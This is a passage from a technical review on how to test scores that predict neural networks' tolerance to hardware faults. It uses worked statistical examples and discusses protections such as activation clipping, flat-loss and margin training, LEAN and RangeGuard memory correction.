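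*TreeFI* uses single bit flips in software because every possible fault can be listed, which gives a known answer to compare with. The paper states that it does not test whether this fault model is realistic. A score that passes such a test still has to be tested against faults in real hardware, which may rank the networks differently.

Changing the measure of failure can also reverse a ranking. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) reports the effects of electromagnetic pulses aimed at a small commercial accelerator during inference. VGG-11 had the lowest rate of persistent faults, at 19%, against 24% for ResNet-18 and 31% for ResNet-50. But it had the highest rate of outright failures, at 40%, against 19% for both ResNets. The paper suggests that VGG-11's larger memory use or longer data transfers gave the pulses more chances to disrupt control or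 communication. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing these results could make a score look successful whether it ranked VGG-11 as more or less fault-tolerant than the ResNets.

### Networks the score has never seen

A score that fits the networks used to develop it can still fail on others. In *PARIS*, Guo, Li and Laguna (2018) objected that earlier methods for predicting how scientific programs respond to transient faults had not been shown to work on unseen programs.

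A score for approximate multipliers seems to have failed in this way. Marchisio, Mrazek and colleagues (2019), in *ReD-CaNe*, studied capsule networks, image classifiers that group neurons into small vectors. They found that 31 of 35 multipliers from the EvoApprox8b library had roughly bell-shaped errors, so they replaced each multiplier with random noise of a matching size:

noise magnitude = σ / (range of the values that receive the noise)

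They then added noise to different parts of two capsule networks to measure how much each part could tolerate, and chose multipliers based on the results.

*Explainable AI-Guided Efficient Approximate DNN Generation for Multi-Pod Systolic Arrays* (2025) tested a noise model of this kind on LeNet-5. Noise of magnitude 0.0736 caused an accuracy loss of 10%, but the multiplier it was meant to represent caused a loss of 60%. The paper concludes that the noise model is unreliable for networks other than DeepCaps. This is probably the noise model from *ReD-CaNe*, since DeepCaps is one of the two networks in that paper.

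The test may have been somewhat unfair, because the value of 0.0736 assumes evenly distributed inputs, and Marchisio and colleagues had warned that the magnitude can change significantly with the network and dataset. Still, someone who relied on the predicted 10% loss would have chosen a circuit that ruined the network's accuracy.

The safest way to test a score that ranks whole networks is to hold out an entire network family from tuning. For example, a researcher could tune the score on VGG and ResNet, then test it unchanged on EfficientNet. Tuning on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 and holding out only ResNet-34 is a much easier test.

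### Baselines that take almost no work

Automated network design often uses quick calculations to predict how well a network will perform after training. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (2023), which uses such calculations to predict resistance to manipulated inputs, names the numbers of weights and operations as the most common baselines. Tolerance scores should also be compared with these two counts, which can be hard to beat.

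In the hardware simulation by Tonetto and colleagues, the number of weights alone had a rank correlation of −0.89 with the share of critical faults across ten networks. A new score would have to do better than that on the same networks, or correctly rank networks of similar size. DeiT-S and ResNet-50 would be a useful pair to test because they are similar in size but differ in tolerance.

Size can also predict the wrong order of networks by error tolerance. *A blueprint for precise and fault-tolerant analog neural networks* studies chips that compute with analog signals, where noise makes some results wrong. The paper starts from a simple estimate that accuracy should begin to fall at about one wrong result per inference. ResNet-50 computes about 29.4 million results per image, and BERT-Large, a language model, computes 358.6 million per input, so by this estimate ResNet-50 should tolerate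 an error rate about 12 times higher.

In the experiments, ResNet-50 fell below 99% of its normal accuracy at an error rate of about 4.5×10⁻⁵. BERT-Large did so only at about 4×10⁻⁴, which is about nine times as high. At those rates, ResNet-50 had roughly 1,300 wrong results per inference and BERT-Large had 143,000. The comparison shows that ranking two networks by their number of operations can put them in the wrong order of tolerance. It doesn't show what makes BERT-Large more tolerant, because the two networks do different tasks.

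### Correlation and error on five invented networks

Suppose five networks all have 90% accuracy without faults, and two scores predict how many percentage points each will lose.

| Network | Measured loss | Predicted by score 1 | Predicted by score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 40 |
| E | 40 | 40 | 50 |

The Pearson correlation, also called linear correlation, measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. If x is the prediction, y the measured loss, and x̄ and ȳ their averages, it is

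r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

For score 1, both averages are 10, the top of the fraction is 1,120 and the bottom is 1,130, so r is 0.99.

Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order. If d is the difference between a network's two ranks, n is the number of networks and there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Score 1 reverses the order of the first four networks, so the differences in rank are 3, 1, 1, 3 and 0. Their squares add up to 20, and ρ is 1 − 120/120 = 0.

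The mean percentage error divides the size of each error by the true value and averages the results. For score 1, the percentage errors are 300%, 50%, 33%, 75% and 0%, and their mean is 92%. Researchers can calculate it for the remaining accuracy instead of the loss. Score 1 predicts an accuracy of 86% for network A, where the true value is 89%, so the error is only 3.4%.

| Measure | Score 1 | Score 2 |
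|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| rank correlation | 0 | 1 |
| mean percentage error of the loss | 92% | 725% |
| mean percentage error of the accuracy | 1.8% | 25% |

An engineer who used score 1 to choose among the first four networks would pick the worst one, even though the score looks excellent on two of these measures. Score 2 would lead to the right choice, although its predicted losses are far too high. A fitted curve could correct those predictions, but no rescaling of score 1 can correct its ranking.

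In published results, too, a stronger correlation can come with a larger prediction error. In *An Architectural Error Metric for CNN-Oriented Approximate Multipliers*, the score for VGG-16 correlated more strongly with accuracy on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but the mean percentage error of the predicted accuracy was about three times as large on ImageNet.

Noise in the measured accuracy losses also weakens their correlation with the score, even if the score is perfect. *HarDNN* (2020) reduces this noise by recording how much each fault changes the value of the network's loss function, instead of whether it changes the predicted class. For ResNet-50, 256 injected faults per channel gave almost the same relative vulnerabilities as 2,048. But a fault can increase the loss function's value without changing any predictions, so a score tested this way still needs to be checked against accuracy.

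### Pooled networks and missing cases

Combining results from several networks can reverse a correlation. Suppose a higher score should mean a higher accuracy loss, and an engineer tests three multipliers in each of two networks. In network A, the scores are 1, 2 and 3 and the losses are 3, 2 and 1 points. In network B, the scores are 11, 12 and 13 and the losses are 13, 12 and 11 points. The score ranks the multipliers backwards in both networks, with a correlation of −1. But the Pearson correlation across all six results is 0.95, because network B has both higher scores and higher losses.

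The pooled correlation can also be negative when the score ranks the multipliers perfectly in each network. If the losses are 11, 12 and 13 in network A and 1, 2 and 3 in network B, for example, it is −0.95. The distortion score could have this problem because it gives the same multiplier a higher score in a network with more multiplications, even if that network is more tolerant. A researcher testing a score for multipliers should therefore report a separate correlation for each network, as was done for the architectural mean error.

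Leaving out the worst cases can change the result just as much. Without network E in the first table, score 1 has a Pearson correlation of −1 instead of 0.99. E's high loss hid that the score ranked all the other networks backwards. In other cases, removing the failures weakens a good score's correlation, because the remaining losses are close together and measurement noise obscures their order.

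Published tests differ in whether they include severe accuracy losses. The results for the architectural mean error cover only losses below 30%, while Alahakoon and colleagues included settings that cut accuracy to below 10%. An engineer who can accept a loss of one percentage point has good reason to ignore total failures when choosing between usable circuits. But researchers should set the cutoff for excluding cases before seeing the scores, and report the correlation with and without the excluded cases.

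### Why four architectures are too few

Four networks, even ones as varied as LeNet, VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, have only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. A score unrelated to tolerance would therefore have a 1 in 24 chance (4.2%) of ranking them perfectly. If the researcher decides only after seeing the results whether a high score means tolerant or fragile, a perfectly reversed order also counts as a success, and the chance doubles to 8.3%.

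A useless score has a one in six chance of reaching a rank correlation of at least 0.8, because four of the 24 possible orders do so. These are the correct order, and the three that differ from it only by swapping two neighbours, which each have a correlation of exactly 0.8. If a researcher tries ten unrelated useless scores, the chance that at least one ranks all four networks perfectly is 1 − (23/24)¹⁰, or about 35%.

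These four families also differ greatly in size. From smallest to largest, they are LeNet-5, EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. At an equal bit error rate, their accuracy losses might well increase in that order. Any score that grows with network size, even a simple count of the weights, would then rank them perfectly.

Adding versions of the same network families provides less evidence than adding the same number of independent networks. Suppose there are four versions of each of four families, and versions of the same family have similar scores and similar losses. If the score happens to put the families in the right order but ranks the versions within each family at random, the rank correlation for the 16 networks will be about 0.94 on average. For 16 independent networks, the probability of such a high value by chance would be less than one in a million. Here it is still about one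 in 24, because only the order of the four families has to be right, and there are 24 possible orders.

Variants within a family are still useful for testing a score. EfficientNet-B3 and B5 responded very differently to some of the sign flips that Galil and colleagues chose, so a score that predicted such differences within several families would be impressive. The researcher should report the correlation within each family separately from how well the score ranks the families.

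Testing ten unrelated architectures would be a better start, but the uncertainty would still be large. If the measured correlation were 0.8, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.95.

### When two curves cross

Even a perfectly designed test can't rescue a score if the networks swap places as the fault rate rises. The argument has four premises:

1. A score gives each network one number, which is the same at every fault rate.
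2. To rank two networks correctly at a given rate, the score must give the better number to the one that loses less accuracy at that rate.
3. At some low rate, network A loses less accuracy than network B.
4. At some higher rate, network B loses less accuracy than network A.

The second and third premises require A to have the better number, and the second and fourth require B to have it. They can't both have the better number, so the score must rank the networks wrongly at one of the two rates. The first two premises only define a score and a correct ranking, so the argument depends on whether the last two are true of real networks.

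The loss curves of two networks must cross in one common situation, when the network that is more accurate without faults also loses less accuracy at low bit error rates. Suppose A has 94% accuracy without faults and B has 90%, on a task with ten equally common classes. At a bit error rate of 0.5, every stored bit is random, so both networks can do no better than guess, and their average accuracy is 10%. A has then lost 84 points and B has lost 80. If A loses less than B at low rates, the curves must cross at some higher rate, even if A's accuracy is never below B's.

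That crossing may occur at a rate too high to matter in practice. *From Arithmetic to Logic* tests bit error rates from 10⁻⁸ to 1, but describes those of 0.01 and above as catastrophic. There is little evidence of crossings at rates low enough to matter. Schorn and colleagues found that one traffic-sign network was much more tolerant than another at low bit error rates but deteriorated faster at high ones, the pattern that leads to a crossing.

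The evidence against a single score is stronger when comparing different fault models rather than different fault rates. In Esposito and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18 reversed between weight errors and arithmetic errors, so no single number can rank this pair correctly for both.

The obvious reply is that a score doesn't have to work everywhere. Its developer can tie it to one fault model and one range of rates, which changes the first premise, because the same network can then have different scores for different conditions. This works well if the curves don't cross within the range. If they do, the score can still predict an average over the range, but the average depends on where the range ends, as in this invented example:

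| Bit error rate | Loss in network A (points) | Loss in network B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 2 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 12 | 5 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 60 | 30 |

A is more tolerant over the two lowest rates, with an average loss of 0.55 points against 1.4 for B, but B is more tolerant over all four, with an average loss of 9.5 points against 18.3 for A. *FT-ClipAct* (2019) uses a similar average, the area under the curve of accuracy against fault rate, to compare protected and unprotected versions of AlexNet and VGG-16. This area is hard to interpret without the range of rates, because changing the range can reverse a ranking, as it does for A and B.

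### The broadest published test

No published tolerance score seems to have been tested on LeNet, VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet together. *ProWAFT* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a "workload criticality score" to layers from ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-Lite to decide which parts of a chip need protection. None of its four research questions concerns how well the score predicts accuracy loss. Its main measure of success is a combined figure that includes a risk estimate calculated from the score itself, so a lower figure isn't independent evidence that the score is right.

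DeepVigor+, which estimates the probability that a single bit flip changes the predicted class, comes closest to a test on several architectures. Ahmadilivani and colleagues used it to compare six networks from three families. For a network with L convolutional layers, the score is

network factor = (1/L) × Σ (N × Vₐ + W × V_w) / (N + W)

where N and W are the numbers of activations and weights in a layer, and Vₐ and V_w are their average vulnerability factors. A layer with 1,000 activations at 4% and 9,000 weights at 1%, for example, contributes (1,000 × 4% + 9,000 × 1%) / 10,000 = 1.3%.

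The test does well on the second step because the paper clearly defines the fault model and the measure of failure. The results are also repeatable, because varying the number of images between 20 and 200 changed the network factors by less than 0.05 points.

It does less well on the first step, because the paper also ranks whole networks but its comparison with fault injection covered only the weights of individual channels. It partly addresses the need for held-out data. The method fits no curve to measured accuracy losses, which reduces the risk of tuning it to particular networks. But the fault injection used the same images as the analysis, and the team chose the cut-off for large errors from its own experiments.

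The channels' factors met the team's one-point standard, but that standard would be too loose to show anything for whole networks. The six networks' factors range only from 1.19% to 2.76%, so a guess of 2% for every network would be within 0.81 points of each factor without ranking the networks.

The paper doesn't compare its ranking with network size, but its data allow the comparison. The table lists the six networks by dataset and gives the number of weights in each network's convolutional layers, calculated from the number of possible bit flips.

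| Dataset | Network | Convolutional layers | Weights (millions) | Order within dataset (1 = least vulnerable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 13 | 14.7 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 20 | 11.2 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 54 | 2.3 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 36 | 21.3 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 20 | 11.2 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 8 | 9.2 | – |

On each dataset, ranking the networks from most weights to fewest gives the same order as DeepVigor+. Depth doesn't predict the order as well, because the deepest network is the most vulnerable on CIFAR-100 and the least vulnerable on ImageNet. The match with weight count is weak evidence, since three networks would fall into a given order by chance one time in six, and two networks one time in two. But these rankings give no reason to choose an analysis that takes minutes over counting the weights.

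The team also concludes that deeper versions of VGG and ResNet are less vulnerable. For VGG, it compares VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, so the difference could come from the dataset. MobileNetV2's ranking depends on how failure is measured. It is the most vulnerable of the six per fault, but Vinck and colleagues calculated a lower failure rate over time for it than for ResNet-18.

A researcher could check the network ranking directly with fairly little effort. For each network, they could repeatedly pick a layer at random, flip one random bit in its weights or activations, and count the changed predictions. With 10,000 faults per network, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 1.19% from 2.76%. Extending the test to all four families would take more work, because DeepVigor+ doesn't yet cover the fully connected layers of LeNet and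 VGG-16.

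## Raising tolerance by training and protection, and what this does to a score

A score that ranks trained networks correctly can become wrong when engineers make one of them more tolerant by limiting its activations, training it differently, or protecting the memory that holds its values. These methods change how much accuracy the network loses under faults but leave its architecture almost unchanged.

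### Clipping activations to their normal range

A flipped high bit usually does harm by making a value very large. Clipping sets an upper limit on each layer's activations, based on the largest values that occur without faults. *FT-ClipAct* (2019) sets any activation above the limit to zero. Ranger, the method Chen, Li and Pattabiraman introduced in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020), reduces such activations to the limit instead.

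Suppose a flipped bit in a weight raises one activation from 2 to 10,000 in a layer whose activations normally stay below 6. The next layer, which produces the class scores, multiplies this activation by 0.1 for the correct class and by 0.4 for a wrong class. All other activations together add 8.8 to the correct class's score and 6.2 to the wrong class's score.

| | Activation | Correct class | Wrong class | Lead of the correct class |
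|---|---|---|---|---|
| no fault | 2 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| fault, no clipping | 10,000 | 1,008.8 | 4,006.2 | −2,997.4 |
| fault, cut back to the limit | 6 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 0.8 |
| fault, set to zero | 0 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 2.6 |

Both kinds of clipping keep the prediction correct, although neither restores the correct activation. Zero is the better replacement here because the correct value, 2, is closer to 0 than to the limit of 6. If the correct value were 5, the limit would be closer. Replacing the faulty activation with 6 reduces the lead by 1.2, so it would not have saved a prediction with a lead of only 1. Clipping also does not correct errors within the normal range, such as an activation that falls from 2 to 0.

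*FT-ClipAct* tunes each layer's activation limit by injecting faults at several rates. It tests four evenly spaced limits, narrows the search to the range around the best one, and repeats. The best limit was always below the largest fault-free activation, so clipping also sets some correct values to zero.

On CIFAR-10, at a weight bit error rate of 5×10⁻⁷, clipping raised AlexNet's average accuracy from 51.16% to 69.36%, close to its fault-free 72.8%. At the same rate, VGG-16 gained 69.49 points; its fault-free accuracy is 82.8%. Clipping also prevented rare collapses. At 5×10⁻⁸, the worst of 50 unprotected AlexNet runs reached only 13.66% accuracy, while the worst clipped run stayed near 72.8%. Clipping must therefore lower fault-free accuracy only slightly. The method needs no retraining, but tuning the clipping limits takes many fault injections. The tests covered only faults in weight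 memory, not in activations or arithmetic units.

Chen and colleagues tested the opposite case, with single bit flips in the processor's arithmetic. They assumed the memory was safe and left out faults in control logic. With Ranger, the share of faults that made a classifier's output wrong fell from 14.92% to 0.44%, and in networks that steer cars it fell from 23.76% to 2.49%. Ranger added 0.53% to the computation on average and didn't lower accuracy. In VGG-16, fault-free values exceeded Ranger's limits in only 5 of 50,000 cases.

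However, *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) found that Ranger made no difference in integer-only networks, because their layers already limit outputs to the 8-bit range.

### Training for a flat loss

If the loss curves less sharply around the trained weights, changing a weight should do less damage. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (Pranto, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a penalty for curvature to the training loss. The penalty is based on the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures along each weight.

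They estimate the trace from random directions instead of computing the full Hessian, H. Each direction v contains +1 or −1 for every weight, chosen at random, and the average of v·Hv over many directions approaches the trace. Suppose two weights have curvatures of 3 and 1, and the entry that links them is 0.5. The direction (1, 1) gives 3 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 5, and (1, −1) gives 3 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. The average is 4, which is the sum of the two curvatures and therefore the trace.

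The gain was large against bit flips chosen to do the most harm. It took 31 flips instead of 13 to reduce ResNet-18 to random guessing on ImageNet, and 29 instead of 11 for ResNet-50.

The gain against random flips is probably much smaller. Pranto and colleagues call a weight erratic if flipping one of its bits can reduce the network's accuracy by more than 10%. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the share of erratic weights fell from 40.1% to 33.6%. Nearly all the dangerous flips were in the highest exponent bit, so an erratic weight has about one dangerous bit, and a random flip would be only about 16% less likely to hit a dangerous bit.

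Other training methods that aim for a flat loss barely helped. In a small digit classifier, 48.3% of weights were erratic after ordinary training, 47.0% to 48.6% after three of these methods, and 38.8% after the new one. This is only weak evidence against curvature as a score, because two of the three methods didn't lower the measured trace either.

The penalty made training on CIFAR-10 almost ten times slower. Applying it only to the last layer of ResNet-50 reduced the slowdown to about 1.2 times, and that network lost one point of fault-free accuracy. The single-flip tests used 32-bit floating-point weights. Pranto and colleagues didn't test approximate multipliers or faults in activations or arithmetic units.

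### Training for a wider margin

*MCEL*, from March 2026, trains the network to give the correct class a larger lead over the others. Ordinary training uses the cross-entropy loss. With two classes and a lead of d, this is

loss = ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

When the correct class's score leads by 3, the loss is already down to 0.05, so training does little to widen the lead further. The new loss subtracts a margin m from the correct class's score before this calculation. With m = 32, a lead of 3 becomes a deficit of 29, which gives a loss of about 29. The loss becomes small only once the lead exceeds 32. The calculation also squeezes all scores smoothly into the range from −100 to 100, which keeps the margin meaningful. The finished network runs without the subtraction or the squeezing.

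In a small network with 4-bit weights that classifies clothing, training with a margin gave 15.32% higher accuracy than ordinary training when 1% of the weight bits were flipped. The gains were smaller with 8-bit weights. This method needs no fault injection during training and almost no extra computation, but too large a margin often lowers fault-free accuracy. The tests covered only random bit flips in the weights of quantized and binary classifiers, not floating-point weights or faults in the arithmetic.

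The average lead grew about 20-fold in the 4-bit networks for clothing and house numbers, and about threefold in those for CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet, where tolerance also improved less. A score based on the margin could therefore reflect this kind of training, but it has to measure the lead relative to the errors that faults cause. Multiplying every weight in the last layer by 20 would make both the lead and the errors that reach the network's outputs 20 times larger.

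### Reshaping the distribution of weight sensitivity

A few weights account for much of the damage that bit flips can do. Rahaman and Bhunia (2026), in *LEAN*, found that the most sensitive 1% of weights in an 8-bit ResNet-18 carried about a fifth of the total estimated damage from flipped sign bits. Their estimate for each weight is

damage = |slope of the loss| × size of the flip

Flipping a weight's sign bit changes that weight by 128 times the layer's scale, which depends on the largest weight in the layer. If the largest weight is 1.27, the scale is 0.01, and a sign-bit flip in any weight changes that weight by 1.28. If training shrinks the largest weight to 0.635, the scale halves and so does the change. One unusually large weight therefore makes every other weight in the layer more sensitive to bit flips.

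LEAN adds two penalties to the loss for ten rounds of extra training. One shrinks the largest 1% of weights in each layer, and the other lowers the slope for the most sensitive 1% of weights in the network. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, the number of weights above the original top-1% threshold fell by a factor of 5 to 13. Fault-free accuracy fell by at most 0.5 points. The extra training takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

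Rahaman and Bhunia also flipped real sign bits to check the estimates. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, flipping the sign bit of one of the 100 most damaging weights they found raised the loss by an average of 0.031 before LEAN and 0.009 after it. The penalty on large weights alone reduced the average increase to 0.012, so it accounts for most of the reduction. The penalty would probably help much less in floating point, where the size of a flip doesn't depend on the largest weight in the layer.

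LEAN training alone doesn't stop an attacker who chooses which bits to flip. After ten flips, accuracy was 81% with LEAN and 41% with ordinary training, but after 100, both networks were at chance. The benefit lasts longer when an error-correcting code covers the most sensitive 1% of weights. After 300 flips, the ordinary network had 17% accuracy, while LEAN networks from three training runs had about 94%. These results assume that the code repairs every flip in the bits it covers, because the team didn't simulate the code.

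There is little evidence on random faults. Flipping the sign bits of randomly chosen weights one at a time had no measurable effect on any version of the network, so LEAN had nothing to improve. The only test with a random bit error rate used 6%, far above the rate in normal operation. The ordinary network lost 7 points to errors in the weights without a code, and a LEAN network lost 1 point, although the code covered 20% of the ordinary network's weights and only 5.3% of the LEAN network's. The team didn't test faults in activations or arithmetic units.

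They also retested Hessian-aware training on the 8-bit ResNet-18 and found almost no benefit. With it, 1.01% of weights were above the threshold, compared with 1.00% under ordinary training, and accuracy after ten chosen flips was 44%, compared with 41%. They used their own ten-round schedule instead of the original recipe, which may have disadvantaged the method. Still, the earlier gain may not carry over to other training schedules.

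### Approximate error correction in memory

RangeGuard, which Ko and colleagues published in May 2026, leaves the network alone and changes how the memory corrects errors. Current GPU memories store 16 extra bits with every 256 bits of data. That is too few to repair some common faults exactly, such as one that corrupts 32 neighbouring bits. RangeGuard uses the same 16 bits to protect only the approximate size of each value:

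1. When the hardware writes data, it gives each value a label for the range its exponent falls in.
2. It calculates the 16 extra bits from these labels, stores them with the data, and discards the labels.
3. When it reads the data, it works out the labels again and uses the extra bits to correct any that have changed.
4. It replaces each value whose label was wrong with a typical value from the correct range.

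In a simple version with four ranges, all magnitudes below 2 share one label and a typical value of 0.5. If a flip turns the weight 0.1 into 3.4×10³⁷, the hardware restores the label and returns 0.5. When this weight multiplies an activation of 2, the product is wrong by 0.8 instead of by about 7×10³⁷. The hardware does not correct a flip that leaves the value in its range, such as one in a fraction bit.

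The tests of RangeGuard mixed single bit flips with clustered faults in weights and activations. An unprotected ResNet-50 lost accuracy sharply at a bit error rate of around 10⁻⁸, but with RangeGuard it stayed near normal up to 10⁻⁷. For the language model Llama-3.2-1B, the corresponding rates were around 10⁻¹⁰ without RangeGuard and 10⁻⁶ with it.

RangeGuard needs no retraining or extra memory, and it doesn't change fault-free values, so it doesn't reduce accuracy when there are no faults. In a GPU simulation, it slowed programs by an average of 0.008%. Unlike ordinary codes, it can't exactly repair single flipped bits, but the memory controller can still use an ordinary code for data that need exact repair. The tests covered only memory faults. RangeGuard can't detect a wrong product from a faulty multiplier, because the hardware would calculate the label from the wrong value.

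### Why a score from structure alone doesn't change

The architecture sensitivity index depends only on layer sizes, pooling and additions. Flat-loss training, margin training and LEAN change only the weights, and RangeGuard changes only the memory. Clipping changes the activation function, which the index does not include. None of these methods therefore changes the index, even when measured tolerance changes greatly.

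This can make the index rank two architectures wrongly. At a bit error rate of 5×10⁻⁷, the unprotected AlexNet in *FT-ClipAct* lost 21.6 points of accuracy. Clipping regained 69.5 points for VGG-16, so VGG-16 must have lost at least that many without clipping and at most 13.3 with it. AlexNet is therefore more tolerant when neither network has clipping, but VGG-16 is more tolerant when only it has clipping. The index ranks them the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in one.

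One can reasonably use the index only to compare architectures with the same training and protection, which is how Schorn and colleagues tested it. But this rules out many practical comparisons, because networks from different sources rarely share a training recipe. Schorn and colleagues note that common training techniques such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also improve tolerance.

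Scores that use the trained weights could reflect some of these changes. The expectations in the table are based on how each score works, not on measurements.

| Method | Structure alone | Slope or curvature of the loss | Margin | Search for harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clipping | no | hardly | hardly | yes |
| flat-loss training | no | yes | possibly | yes |
| margin training | no | possibly | yes | yes |
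| LEAN | no | yes, if it includes the size of the flip | possibly | yes |
| RangeGuard | no | no | no | no |

Clipping rarely changes fault-free activations, so it has little effect on the slopes, curvatures or margins that engineers measure without faults. A search that sends large errors through the network, as DeepVigor does, would detect the protection that clipping adds. DeepVigor+ would miss some of that protection, because it counts every error above 2¹⁰ as critical without testing it. The rise from 2 to 10,000 in the clipping example is one such error.

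A wider margin would also change the result of a search. In the earlier DeepVigor example, the correct class led by 2, and two of a neuron's 32 bits were critical. If training doubled the lead and errors had the same effect as before, the neuron's output would have to fall by more than 8 instead of 4 to change the prediction. Flipping the highest exponent bit lowers the output by only 5, so only the sign bit would still be critical, and the neuron's vulnerability factor would halve.

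A score calculated from the network alone cannot reflect the effect of RangeGuard, because RangeGuard does not change the network. The score would also need a fault model that includes the memory's error correction.

Even a score that responds to training can be misleading if the training directly minimizes it. When Rahaman and Bhunia used only the penalty on slopes, at a high setting, flipping one of the network's 100 most damaging weights still raised the loss by 0.031, the same as before, and fault-free accuracy dropped by a point. Yet the share of weights above the sensitivity threshold fell from 1.00% to 0.35%, which by that score made the network much more tolerant.
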